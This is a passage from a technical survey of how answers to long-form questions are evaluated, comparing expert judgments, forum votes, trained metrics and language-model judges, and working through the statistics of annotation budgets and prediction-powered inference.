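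Each doubling of the training comparisons raised that model's accuracy by only about 1.8 percentage points. Going from 16,000 to 32,000 comparisons would take another 2,700 hours of work, and the doubling after that would take 5,300. If the trend continued, a gain of 9 points would require half a million comparisons and more than 80,000 hours. It probably wouldn't, since contractors agreed with each other only 73% of the time and no model can predict choices that are partly random. Doubling the model's size helped even less, adding about 0.4 points.

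Confirming small improvements in the system also takes many human judgments. Doubling the number of human-written example answers raised WebGPT's predicted score by 0.13 points on the scale described above, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons against the earlier version. An evaluator would need about 1,900 human comparisons, or more than 300 hours, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Nakano and colleagues instead relied on a trained model's scores for these experiments.

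### One judgment on many questions, or several on fewer

An evaluator with money for 600 judgments could collect one judgment on each of 600 questions or three on each of 200. If the goal is to find out which system wins more often, using more questions is better.

A win rate is an average over questions, and a system's chance of winning can vary a lot between them. Suppose system A wins 80% of the time on half of the questions and 30% on the other half, for 55% overall. With 600 questions judged once each, the standard error is 2.0 points. With 200 questions judged three times each, it is 2.5 points, and reaching 2.0 would take about 900 judgments at three per question. Adding questions reduces both the error from individual annotators and the chance that the sample contains too many questions that suit A, while repeating questions reduces only the annotator error.

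For long answers, a second judgment on the same pair isn't much cheaper than a judgment on a new pair, because the second annotator still has to read both answers from the beginning. The evaluator only avoids having to find another question and generate answers to it.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, tested this with nearly 140,000 ratings of translated passages by professional translators. They simulated small studies by repeatedly sampling the data, and measured how often a second study confirmed every significant difference found in the first. For a fixed number of ratings, they recommend rating as many items as possible, once each. They also recommend dividing the work equally among raters and having the same rater judge every system's version of a text, so that a harsh rater is harsh to all of them. They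 warn that other tasks may have different sources of noise. Raters may well disagree more about explanations than about translation errors.

*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found much the same for labels of emotions in conversation. Spreading a fixed budget over more items worked better than concentrating it on fewer at all 15 budgets tested, and the difference was significant at 14. A further label on the same item helped predict how other people would label it, but the label after that helped less than half as much.

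Other studies favour more judgments per item. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated ratings of offensive and toxic posts and found that even five to ten per item were too few for many common measures. In some cases, collecting up to 100 per item gave more reproducible results than spreading the same total over more items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) also found that collecting more responses per item was an efficient way to reach a significant result, once the analysis allowed for differences between raters.

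The disagreement is mostly about what the ratings are for. When people differ over whether a post is offensive, a researcher may want to know how closely a model matches the full range of opinion, which takes more than one rating per post. Most comparisons of question-answering systems instead count which model wins on more items, and for that measure Homan and colleagues also found it better to have more items with fewer ratings each.

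Choosing the questions more carefully does not reliably reduce the number of judgments needed. Lee shows that if the difference between two models is spread evenly over many types of question, no way of distributing the judgments does much better than sampling each type in proportion. Concentrating on a few types helps only when most of the difference lies there. Lee also argues that a fixed, carefully chosen set of questions makes differences easier to detect, and found about 1.5 times less variation between questions on one such set than on Chatbot Arena. But the typical margin between models was also slightly smaller on the fixed set (28.5 points against 32.1), so the advantage is far from certain. A narrower set is also less representative of the questions people will really ask.

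Some purposes still require several judgments per pair. An evaluator needs at least two to measure agreement, and needs a reliable label for each pair to test whether an automatic judge is right about particular answers. Hwang and colleagues wanted to do both, so it made sense to have two experts rank the reports for every question. If they had only wanted to rank the systems, they could have used the same 400 rankings to cover 360 questions, with a second expert on 40 of them. That would have given them 1,080 pairs of reports instead of 600, including 120 on which they could still measure agreement.

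## Replacing some human judgments with votes, trained models and language models

Most research groups can't pay for hundreds of expert comparisons every time they change a system, so they look for cheaper substitutes for some of them. Forum votes are free because readers have already cast them. An automatic judge costs far less than a person and can judge answers that nobody has read. It may be a model trained on human preferences or a general language model instructed to choose between two answers.

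### Forum votes

Reddit votes only weakly predicted which answers the experts hired by Xu and colleagues preferred. The experts chose the more popular of two Reddit answers 62.4% of the time, averaged over the seven fields, or in 74 of 115 cases (64%) if every judgment counts equally. Disagreement among the experts doesn't explain the low figure, because they agreed with one another more on these pairs than on pairs that included a model's answer.

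Votes also exist only for answers that someone has posted, so an evaluator can't use them to compare a new system's answers with others. Votes are mainly useful for training and testing automatic judges.

Jahan and colleagues did both with LFQA-HP-1M, a dataset of 1.3 million preferences released in February 2026. They combined three existing collections: about 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, about 17,000 comparisons compiled by Xu and colleagues, and SHP-2, which has 4.8 million replies from Reddit and Stack Exchange. The first two are so small that at least 95% of the 1.3 million preferences must come from the votes in SHP-2.

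SHP-2 infers the preferences in those pairs from scores and timing, without anyone comparing the two answers. If one reply was written later than another but has a higher score, it counts as the preferred one. Earlier replies usually have longer to collect votes, so the rule keeps only the cases where the later reply overcame that disadvantage. This is a sensible precaution, but someone who writes later can read the earlier reply and add what it left out, and both sites tend to show popular replies first, which brings them more votes.

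Many of the prompts were not long-form questions, so Jahan and colleagues filtered them by giving their definition as instructions to a language model, Llama 4 Scout, which cost 50 to 60 times less than GPT-4o. In a test on 100 questions, measured against the majority judgment of human annotators, 92% of the questions Llama accepted fitted the definition, but it accepted only 59% of all those that fitted. For the full dataset, Jahan and colleagues kept only the prompts that the model accepted with a probability of 100%, which reduced about 900,000 prompts to 300,000 questions.

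They also tried the filter on 24,331 questions from the forum Explain Like I'm Five. The model was fully confident about 20,048 of them and accepted 19,224 of those as long-form, which they report as 95.89% accuracy. That figure assumes that every question on the forum is long-form, and it excludes questions on which the model was less confident. The filter kept 79% of all the questions. Losing good questions matters little when there are so many, although the ones that remain may be unusually easy to classify.

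The larger problem is that the dataset doesn't record what voters knew about the subject, whether they read both replies, or whether they checked any facts. Voters also had no instructions, and may upvote a reply because it is correct, funny, or agrees with their views. Averaging over 1.3 million preferences removes nearly all the random error, but it doesn't remove a shared taste for confident or entertaining answers.

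### Trained metrics in 2023

Xu and colleagues' test of ROUGE was part of a larger comparison of automatic metrics. They gathered 3,478 overall preferences from their own experts, WebGPT and the *Hurdles* study, and tried 12 existing and newly trained metrics. For the trained ones, they used WebGPT's comparisons to teach two language models to predict which answer people would prefer. One was Longformer, a small model designed for long texts, and the other was a version of GPT-3 called Curie. These are the percentages of human choices that each method matched:

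| Method | Experts | WebGPT, human against model | WebGPT, model against model | *Hurdles*, human against model | *Hurdles*, model against model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the longer answer | 68 | 52 | 57 | 61 | 48 |
| RankGen, which scores how well an answer fits the question | 60 | 58 | 52 | 63 | 54 |
| Trained Longformer | 67 | 62 | 59 | 60 | 62 |
| Trained GPT-3 | 69 | 55 | 59 | 60 | 51 |
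| Agreement between people | 80 | 73 | 73 | – | – |

No method was reliable across all five sets. On the experts' choices, the trained GPT-3 beat the rule of choosing the longer answer by one percentage point, or one or two of the 129 pairs. On the *Hurdles* comparisons between human and machine answers, always choosing the human answer would have scored 81%, but both trained models scored 60%. They were trained on WebGPT's comparisons, in which human and machine answers were much closer in quality, and evidently rated the weak *Hurdles* machine answers too highly.

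Giving Longformer the evidence documents made little difference. Its accuracy fell from 62% to 60% when it compared a WebGPT answer with a human one, and rose from 59% to 61% when both answers came from models. QAFactEval, a metric that checks an answer's claims against the documents, matched 69% of people's judgments of factual accuracy, more than any other metric, but only 50% and 54% of their overall preferences. This fits the evidence from human annotators. Documents clearly help them judge facts but may have little effect on which answer they prefer.

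These models were small by today's standards, so their failures are weak evidence about what current language models can do. The length rule is still a useful check, because the accuracy of a judge that can't beat it doesn't show that the judge can assess the content of the answers.

### Language models predicting votes

Evaluators now usually give a general language model the question and both answers and ask which is better. Jahan and colleagues tested three models this way on a sample from their dataset. They asked each model three times about every pair and took its most common reply. They compared these models with their own linear model, which predicts the preferred answer from scores for nine qualities.

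| Judge | Human labels matched |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.4% |
| GPT-4o with definitions of the nine qualities | 69.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 68.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.3% |
| Linear model on nine scores | 68.3% |
| ModernBERT, a small model trained on the same data | 66.4% |

The top five are too close to rank. It is also hard to say how good 69% is, because about 70% of the sample came from votes, and votes don't measure how often two careful readers would agree. If Xu and colleagues' experts are typical, an expert would match the votes only about 64% of the time. A judge that reached 90% on this dataset would probably be very good at predicting which answers are popular.

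The linear model is less simple than it looks, because language models produced several of the nine scores it combines. Its advantage is that anyone can read its weights, which show that, surprisingly, relevance counts against an answer. Jahan and colleagues suggest that very detailed answers score well on relevance but put readers off. The scores for different qualities may also overlap so much that their individual weights mean little. In either case, training a system to maximise this score would reward it for straying from the question.

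Jahan and colleagues also looked for signs that the language models were responding to something other than quality:

- **Position.** When they swapped the order of the answers, Gemini's accuracy fell by 2.0 points and Llama's by 1.7, while GPT-4o's rose by 0.5. These changes may understate the problem. If swapping turns 50 correct choices into wrong ones and 50 wrong choices into correct ones, accuracy stays the same.
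- **Length.** GPT-4o disagreed with the human label in 419 pairs. It had chosen the longer answer in 248 of them and the shorter one in 171. Gemini also leaned towards longer answers, and Llama did so only slightly.
- **Consistency.** A judge that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. GPT-4o broke this rule in 4.7% of tests, Llama in 12.2% and Gemini in 15.3%. Choosing at random would break it at least a quarter of the time.
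- **Spelling.** Small changes to the letters in important words cut GPT-4o's accuracy by about a tenth, from 69% to roughly 62%. Replacing words with synonyms cut it by less than 3%.

The spelling result is the hardest to interpret. Jahan and colleagues assumed that the changes would not affect human preferences, but a reader may well think less of an answer full of misspellings.

They describe their linear model as free of position and length bias. It can't have a position bias because it scores each answer separately, but length could still influence it, since a longer answer is more likely to look complete.

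### Judging with a reference answer

The annotators for LFQA-E compared each pair of responses with a trusted reference, and Fan, Ling and colleagues gave automatic judges the same reference. The judges could choose either response or a tie. Three people with doctorates, who followed the original annotators' procedure, provided a human baseline. The percentages of labels matched were:

| Judge | English | Chinese |
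|---|---|---|
| People with doctorates | 83.3 | 76.5 |
| GPT-5 | 64.8 | 60.1 |
| o1-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering | 62.9 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, a general model | 63.5 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 53.2 |
| RM-R1, a model trained to predict preferences | 65.7 | 53.2 |
| Auto-J, a small model trained to evaluate answers | 66.8 | 51.9 |
| ROUGE | 55.5 | 49.7 |
| Choose the longer response | 42.8 | 52.6 |

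GPT-5 trailed people by 17 points, averaged over the two languages. Some of the gap arises because the models tend not to call ties. Without the tied pairs, GPT-4o's average rose from 57.5% to 63.9%, and o1-mini's from 60.9% to 65.8%. Fan, Ling and colleagues also found that the models often failed to pick out the key points in a response or to mark it down for irrelevant and incorrect material, both of which the human procedure required.

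The results depended heavily on the setup. Several copies of GPT-4o debating the answers scored 70.7% in English but only 49.9% in Chinese. DeepSeek-R1 normally scored 59.6% in English, but it scored 2.7% with randomness in its wording turned off. Guessing among three options would score about 33%, so most of its replies in that setting must have been unusable rather than mistaken.

In English, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B barely agreed with each other beyond chance (kappa was 0.055), even though each matched the human labels more than 60% of the time. Choosing one model over the other could therefore noticeably change the verdicts.

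Fan, Ling and colleagues also ran several judges on the expert comparisons from Xu and colleagues. Qwen2.5-32B matched the experts' choices in 74.2% of comparisons, GPT-4o in 70.0% and GPT-5 in 68.9%. On this small set, GPT-4o and GPT-5, two of the leading models of their time, did hardly better than the length rule, which had matched 68%.

In *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a human-written answer helps an automatic judge. They collected four human judgments on each of 1,752 pairs of responses to a wide range of requests, then ran each automatic judge with and without the human-written answer. Including the answer raised agreement with people from 59.4% to 62.6% for GPT-4 and from 66.2% to 67.9% for a large Llama model. For a much smaller Llama model, agreement fell from 58.7% to 56.8%, perhaps because it couldn't make good use of the extra text.

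On open questions, however, such as whether tomatoes contain MSG, the human-written answer lowered the large Llama model's agreement with people from 58.5% to 55.3%. Always choosing the shorter response scored 61.6% on these questions, higher than the 59.5% agreement among people. Most of these responses were probably much shorter than a research report, but the result suggests that a reference may steer a judge towards one good answer when there are many.

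### Learning the criteria from preferences

A language model can also write its own criteria for each question before judging. Lv and colleagues trained models to do this using their experts' choices between research reports. The training worked as follows:

1. The model reads a question and writes a list of criteria, each with a weight.
2. A second language model scores both reports from 1 to 10 on every criterion and takes the weighted average.
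3. The first model receives a reward if the report that the experts preferred has the higher average, and a penalty if it doesn't.

It also received a smaller reward when another language model thought the criteria were sensible, and a penalty if the list was in the wrong format. On pairs held back from training, the methods matched the experts' majority choice this often:

| Method | Pairs matched |
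|---|---|
| One general set of criteria for every question | 48.8% |
| GPT-5 choosing a report directly | 59.9% |
| Criteria written by GPT-5 for each question | 60.8% |
| Trained model, rewarded only for sensible-looking criteria | 61.5% |
| Trained model, rewarded only for matching the experts | 64.8% |
| Trained model, rewarded for both | 65.7% |

The last three rows are for Qwen3-30B, a much smaller model than GPT-5. The test had about 565 pairs, so the lead of nearly 6 points over GPT-5 is probably real, but the last row's lead over the one above it could easily be chance. Training on the experts' preferences evidently gave the model information about their taste that GPT-5 lacked. The same 16 people supplied both the training and the test labels, so the results don't show whether other experts would share that taste.

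The general criteria did no better than chance. Criteria that suit every question can separate a good report from a bad one, but Lv and colleagues had kept only the two best reports for each question, and both would probably meet most general criteria.

### Swapping one judge for another

The judge that Hwang and colleagues tested used Gemini 2.5 Flash. It agreed with experts 51.6% of the time, almost as often as the experts agreed with each other (55.0%). Because Gemini 2.5 Flash is fairly cheap, they repeated the analysis with more powerful models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the experts on 57.1% of pairs, GPT-5.1 on 55.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 52.0% and GPT-5 on 51.5%, though they ran GPT-5 on only half the questions because of its cost. Allowing Claude to reason before answering lowered its agreement to 53.3%.

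A better model therefore brought little improvement. The judges' overall scores also correlated strongly with one another (0.73 to 0.92), unlike the verdicts in LFQA-E, probably because every judge here followed the same detailed scoring procedure. If the judges tend to make the same mistakes, averaging their scores will remove less error than averaging scores from several people.

In other studies, the gap between how often experts agree with each other and how often they agree with an automated judge has varied. Among the published figures that Hwang and colleagues collected, agreement for OpenScholar was 68% between experts and 50% between experts and the judge. For ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions drawn from survey articles, the figures were 84% and 75%. The systems and the rules for ties differed, so these figures don't show which judge was best, but in both cases the judge agreed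 with experts less often than a second expert did.

### Results from late 2026

The newest tests of language models as judges come from related tasks. In *InsightPro* (November 2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas on six qualities. GPT-6 Astra's scores had an average correlation of 0.59 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.57 between experts. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, reached 0.43. All the systems being compared had used Astra to generate their ideas, so using it as a judge shouldn't have favoured any of them.

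*Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), from October, had people and models choose between research ideas. GPT-5.6 Sol gave exactly the same verdict as a person in 63.7% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 65.0%, while two people did so in only 44.0%. Most of these disagreements involved ties, and the low agreement between people mostly reflects how differently they use ties. Models avoided contradicting people outright about as often as people avoided contradicting each other, in 90.0% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, 92.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 90.0% for two people.

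*DSArena* (2026), also from November, is less encouraging. It compared language models with human voters on 500 pairs of reports by data science agents, and the models and voters disagreed on about a third of the pairs. People leaned towards reports with more figures and pages and towards agents that finished faster. The models more often favoured agents that had used more tools and produced more files. Because of these differences, the models' ranking of the agents matched the human ranking only loosely.

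Model judges have clearly improved, and the best may now be able to replace one expert on a panel that scores short research ideas. But a one-page idea is much easier to judge than a report with 50 citations, and none of these studies tested judges on answers to long-form questions.

### Validating a judge against the labels it replaces

Evaluators trust an automated judge because it agrees with people, then use it instead of asking people. This circularity causes several problems.

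A model trained on human judgments can reproduce the annotators' errors. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that human labels are an unreliable gold standard because annotators defer to apparent authority and overlook false information, and that judges trained on such labels will do the same. Language models can also favour answers with citations even when the citations are invented.

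A validation study covers only the answers in it. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tests judges partly on 200 Chinese reports by four research agents from 2025, using human scores collected for *DeepResearch Bench*. Reusing the scores saves a great deal of work, but a later system may make fewer obvious mistakes and more subtle ones. Checking whether the judge can handle those requires new human judgments, which are the expense it was meant to avoid.

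Lv and colleagues used human judgments to help train their system, but language models to evaluate it. Experts first compared reports, and their choices were used to train a model to write criteria. Those criteria were then used to train a system that writes reports. It scored 49.3 on *DeepResearch Bench*, compared with 43.4 for the same system trained on GPT-5's criteria. Nobody asked the experts whether they preferred the new reports. They might well have, since the criteria came from their own choices, but the system may also have learned to write what language models reward.

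Judging an automatic evaluator by its agreement with annotators also assumes that the annotator is right whenever the two disagree. This assumption was reasonable for ROUGE, but it is much less safe for a model that may know more about the subject than the annotator.

Planted errors can expose some of these problems. The practical remedy for the rest is to keep collecting a few human judgments on each new system and measure how far the machine's judgments differ from them.

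### Correcting many machine judgments with a few human ones

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a statistical method for combining the two. It makes no assumptions about how the machine works or how accurate it is. For an average such as a win rate, the formula has two parts, which *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) calls the prediction average and the bias correction:

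estimate = average machine judgment on many items + average of (human − machine) on the labelled items

Suppose a language model compares systems A and B on 10,000 questions and picks A in 62%. People and the model then both judge another 400 questions, drawn at random from the same source, with these results:

| | Model picked A | Model picked B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People picked A | 216 | 4 | 220 |
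| People picked B | 36 | 144 | 180 |
| Total | 252 | 148 | 400 |

People picked A for 55% of these questions and the model picked it for 63%, so the model overrates A by 8 points. The corrected win rate is 62 − 8 = 54%.

This estimate is more precise than the human judgments alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for its variance, which in this case amounts to:

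variance = *p*(1 − *p*)/*N* + (*d* − *b*²)/*n*

Here *p* is the model's win rate for A on the *N* unlabelled questions, *d* is the share of the *n* labelled questions on which people and the model disagreed, and *b* is the difference between their win rates. With *p* = 0.62, *N* = 10,000, *d* = 0.10, *b* = 0.08 and *n* = 400, the standard error is 1.6 points. With the 400 human judgments alone it would be 2.5 points, and reducing it to 1.6 without the model would take about 960 human judgments. The 95% confidence interval is about 51% to 57%, compared with 50% to 60% without the model.

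Adding machine judgments reduces only the first part of the variance, which is already tiny here. The second part depends on the number of human judgments and on how often the machine judgments differ from them.

### When the saving is small

The judge in this example agreed with people 90% of the time, far more often than the judges of long answers described above. If it instead agreed with them 69% of the time, as GPT-4o did on LFQA-HP-1M, and the win rates stayed the same, *d* would be 0.31 and the standard error would be 2.8 points, which is larger than it would be without the judge.

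*PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the machine's judgments a weight, λ, and choosing it from the data. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes the estimate as:

estimate = λ × (average machine judgment on the unlabelled items) + average of (human − λ × machine) on the labelled items

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 uses only the human judgments. The best weight for the weaker judge is about 0.37. The estimate is then 54.6% with a standard error of 2.3 points, which is as precise as an estimate from about 460 human judgments alone, rather than 400. The judge's 10,000 comparisons therefore add only as much precision as about 60 more human judgments would.

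The saving depends on the correlation, *r*, between the machine's choices and an annotator's. Even with unlimited machine judgments, the method reduces the number of human judgments needed by a share of at most *r*². If people and the machine each pick A about half the time, *r* is twice their agreement minus 1. An evaluator who would otherwise need 780 human comparisons, enough to detect a 55% win rate, would then need:

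| Agreement between machine and annotator | Human judgments saved | Human comparisons still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4% | 750 |
| 70% | 16% | 655 |
| 80% | 36% | 500 |
| 90% | 64% | 280 |

At 70% agreement, the evaluator saves 125 comparisons, or about 21 hours at WebGPT's pace. That saving is worthwhile if the evaluator is already running, but it won't change how much annotation a small team can do.

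Noise in the human judgments also limits the saving. A favourable estimate from the agreement rate among WebGPT's contractors is that each was right 84% of the time. In that case, an automated judge that always picked the better answer would match a given contractor on 84% of pairs and save 46% of the human judgments, so the evaluator would still need about 420.

High agreement can also be misleading when one system usually wins. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to predict human choices in 5,360 comparisons involving an older model, GPT-4-1106-Preview. GPT-5.2 matched 68.34% of the choices, but people had preferred the older model about 76% of the time. Leaving ties aside, always picking the older model would therefore have matched more choices than GPT-5.2 did. That rule would still save no human annotation, because a constant verdict has no correlation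 with human choices. If GPT-5.2 also picked the older model 76% of the time, its 68% agreement would correspond to a correlation of only 0.13 and would save less than 2% of the annotation.

The method also requires the labelled questions to be a random sample, so an evaluator can't send people only the pairs on which the machine was unsure and then apply this formula. If the evaluator adjusts the judge's instructions to fit the same 400 labels used to measure its bias, the correction will be too small. Each new pair of systems also needs its own labels, because a judge that overrates long answers will favour one system in some comparisons and neither in others.

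The method estimates the result the evaluator would get if the same kind of annotators judged every question. If those annotators overlook invented citations that the machine detects, the correction treats the difference as the machine's bias and removes it.
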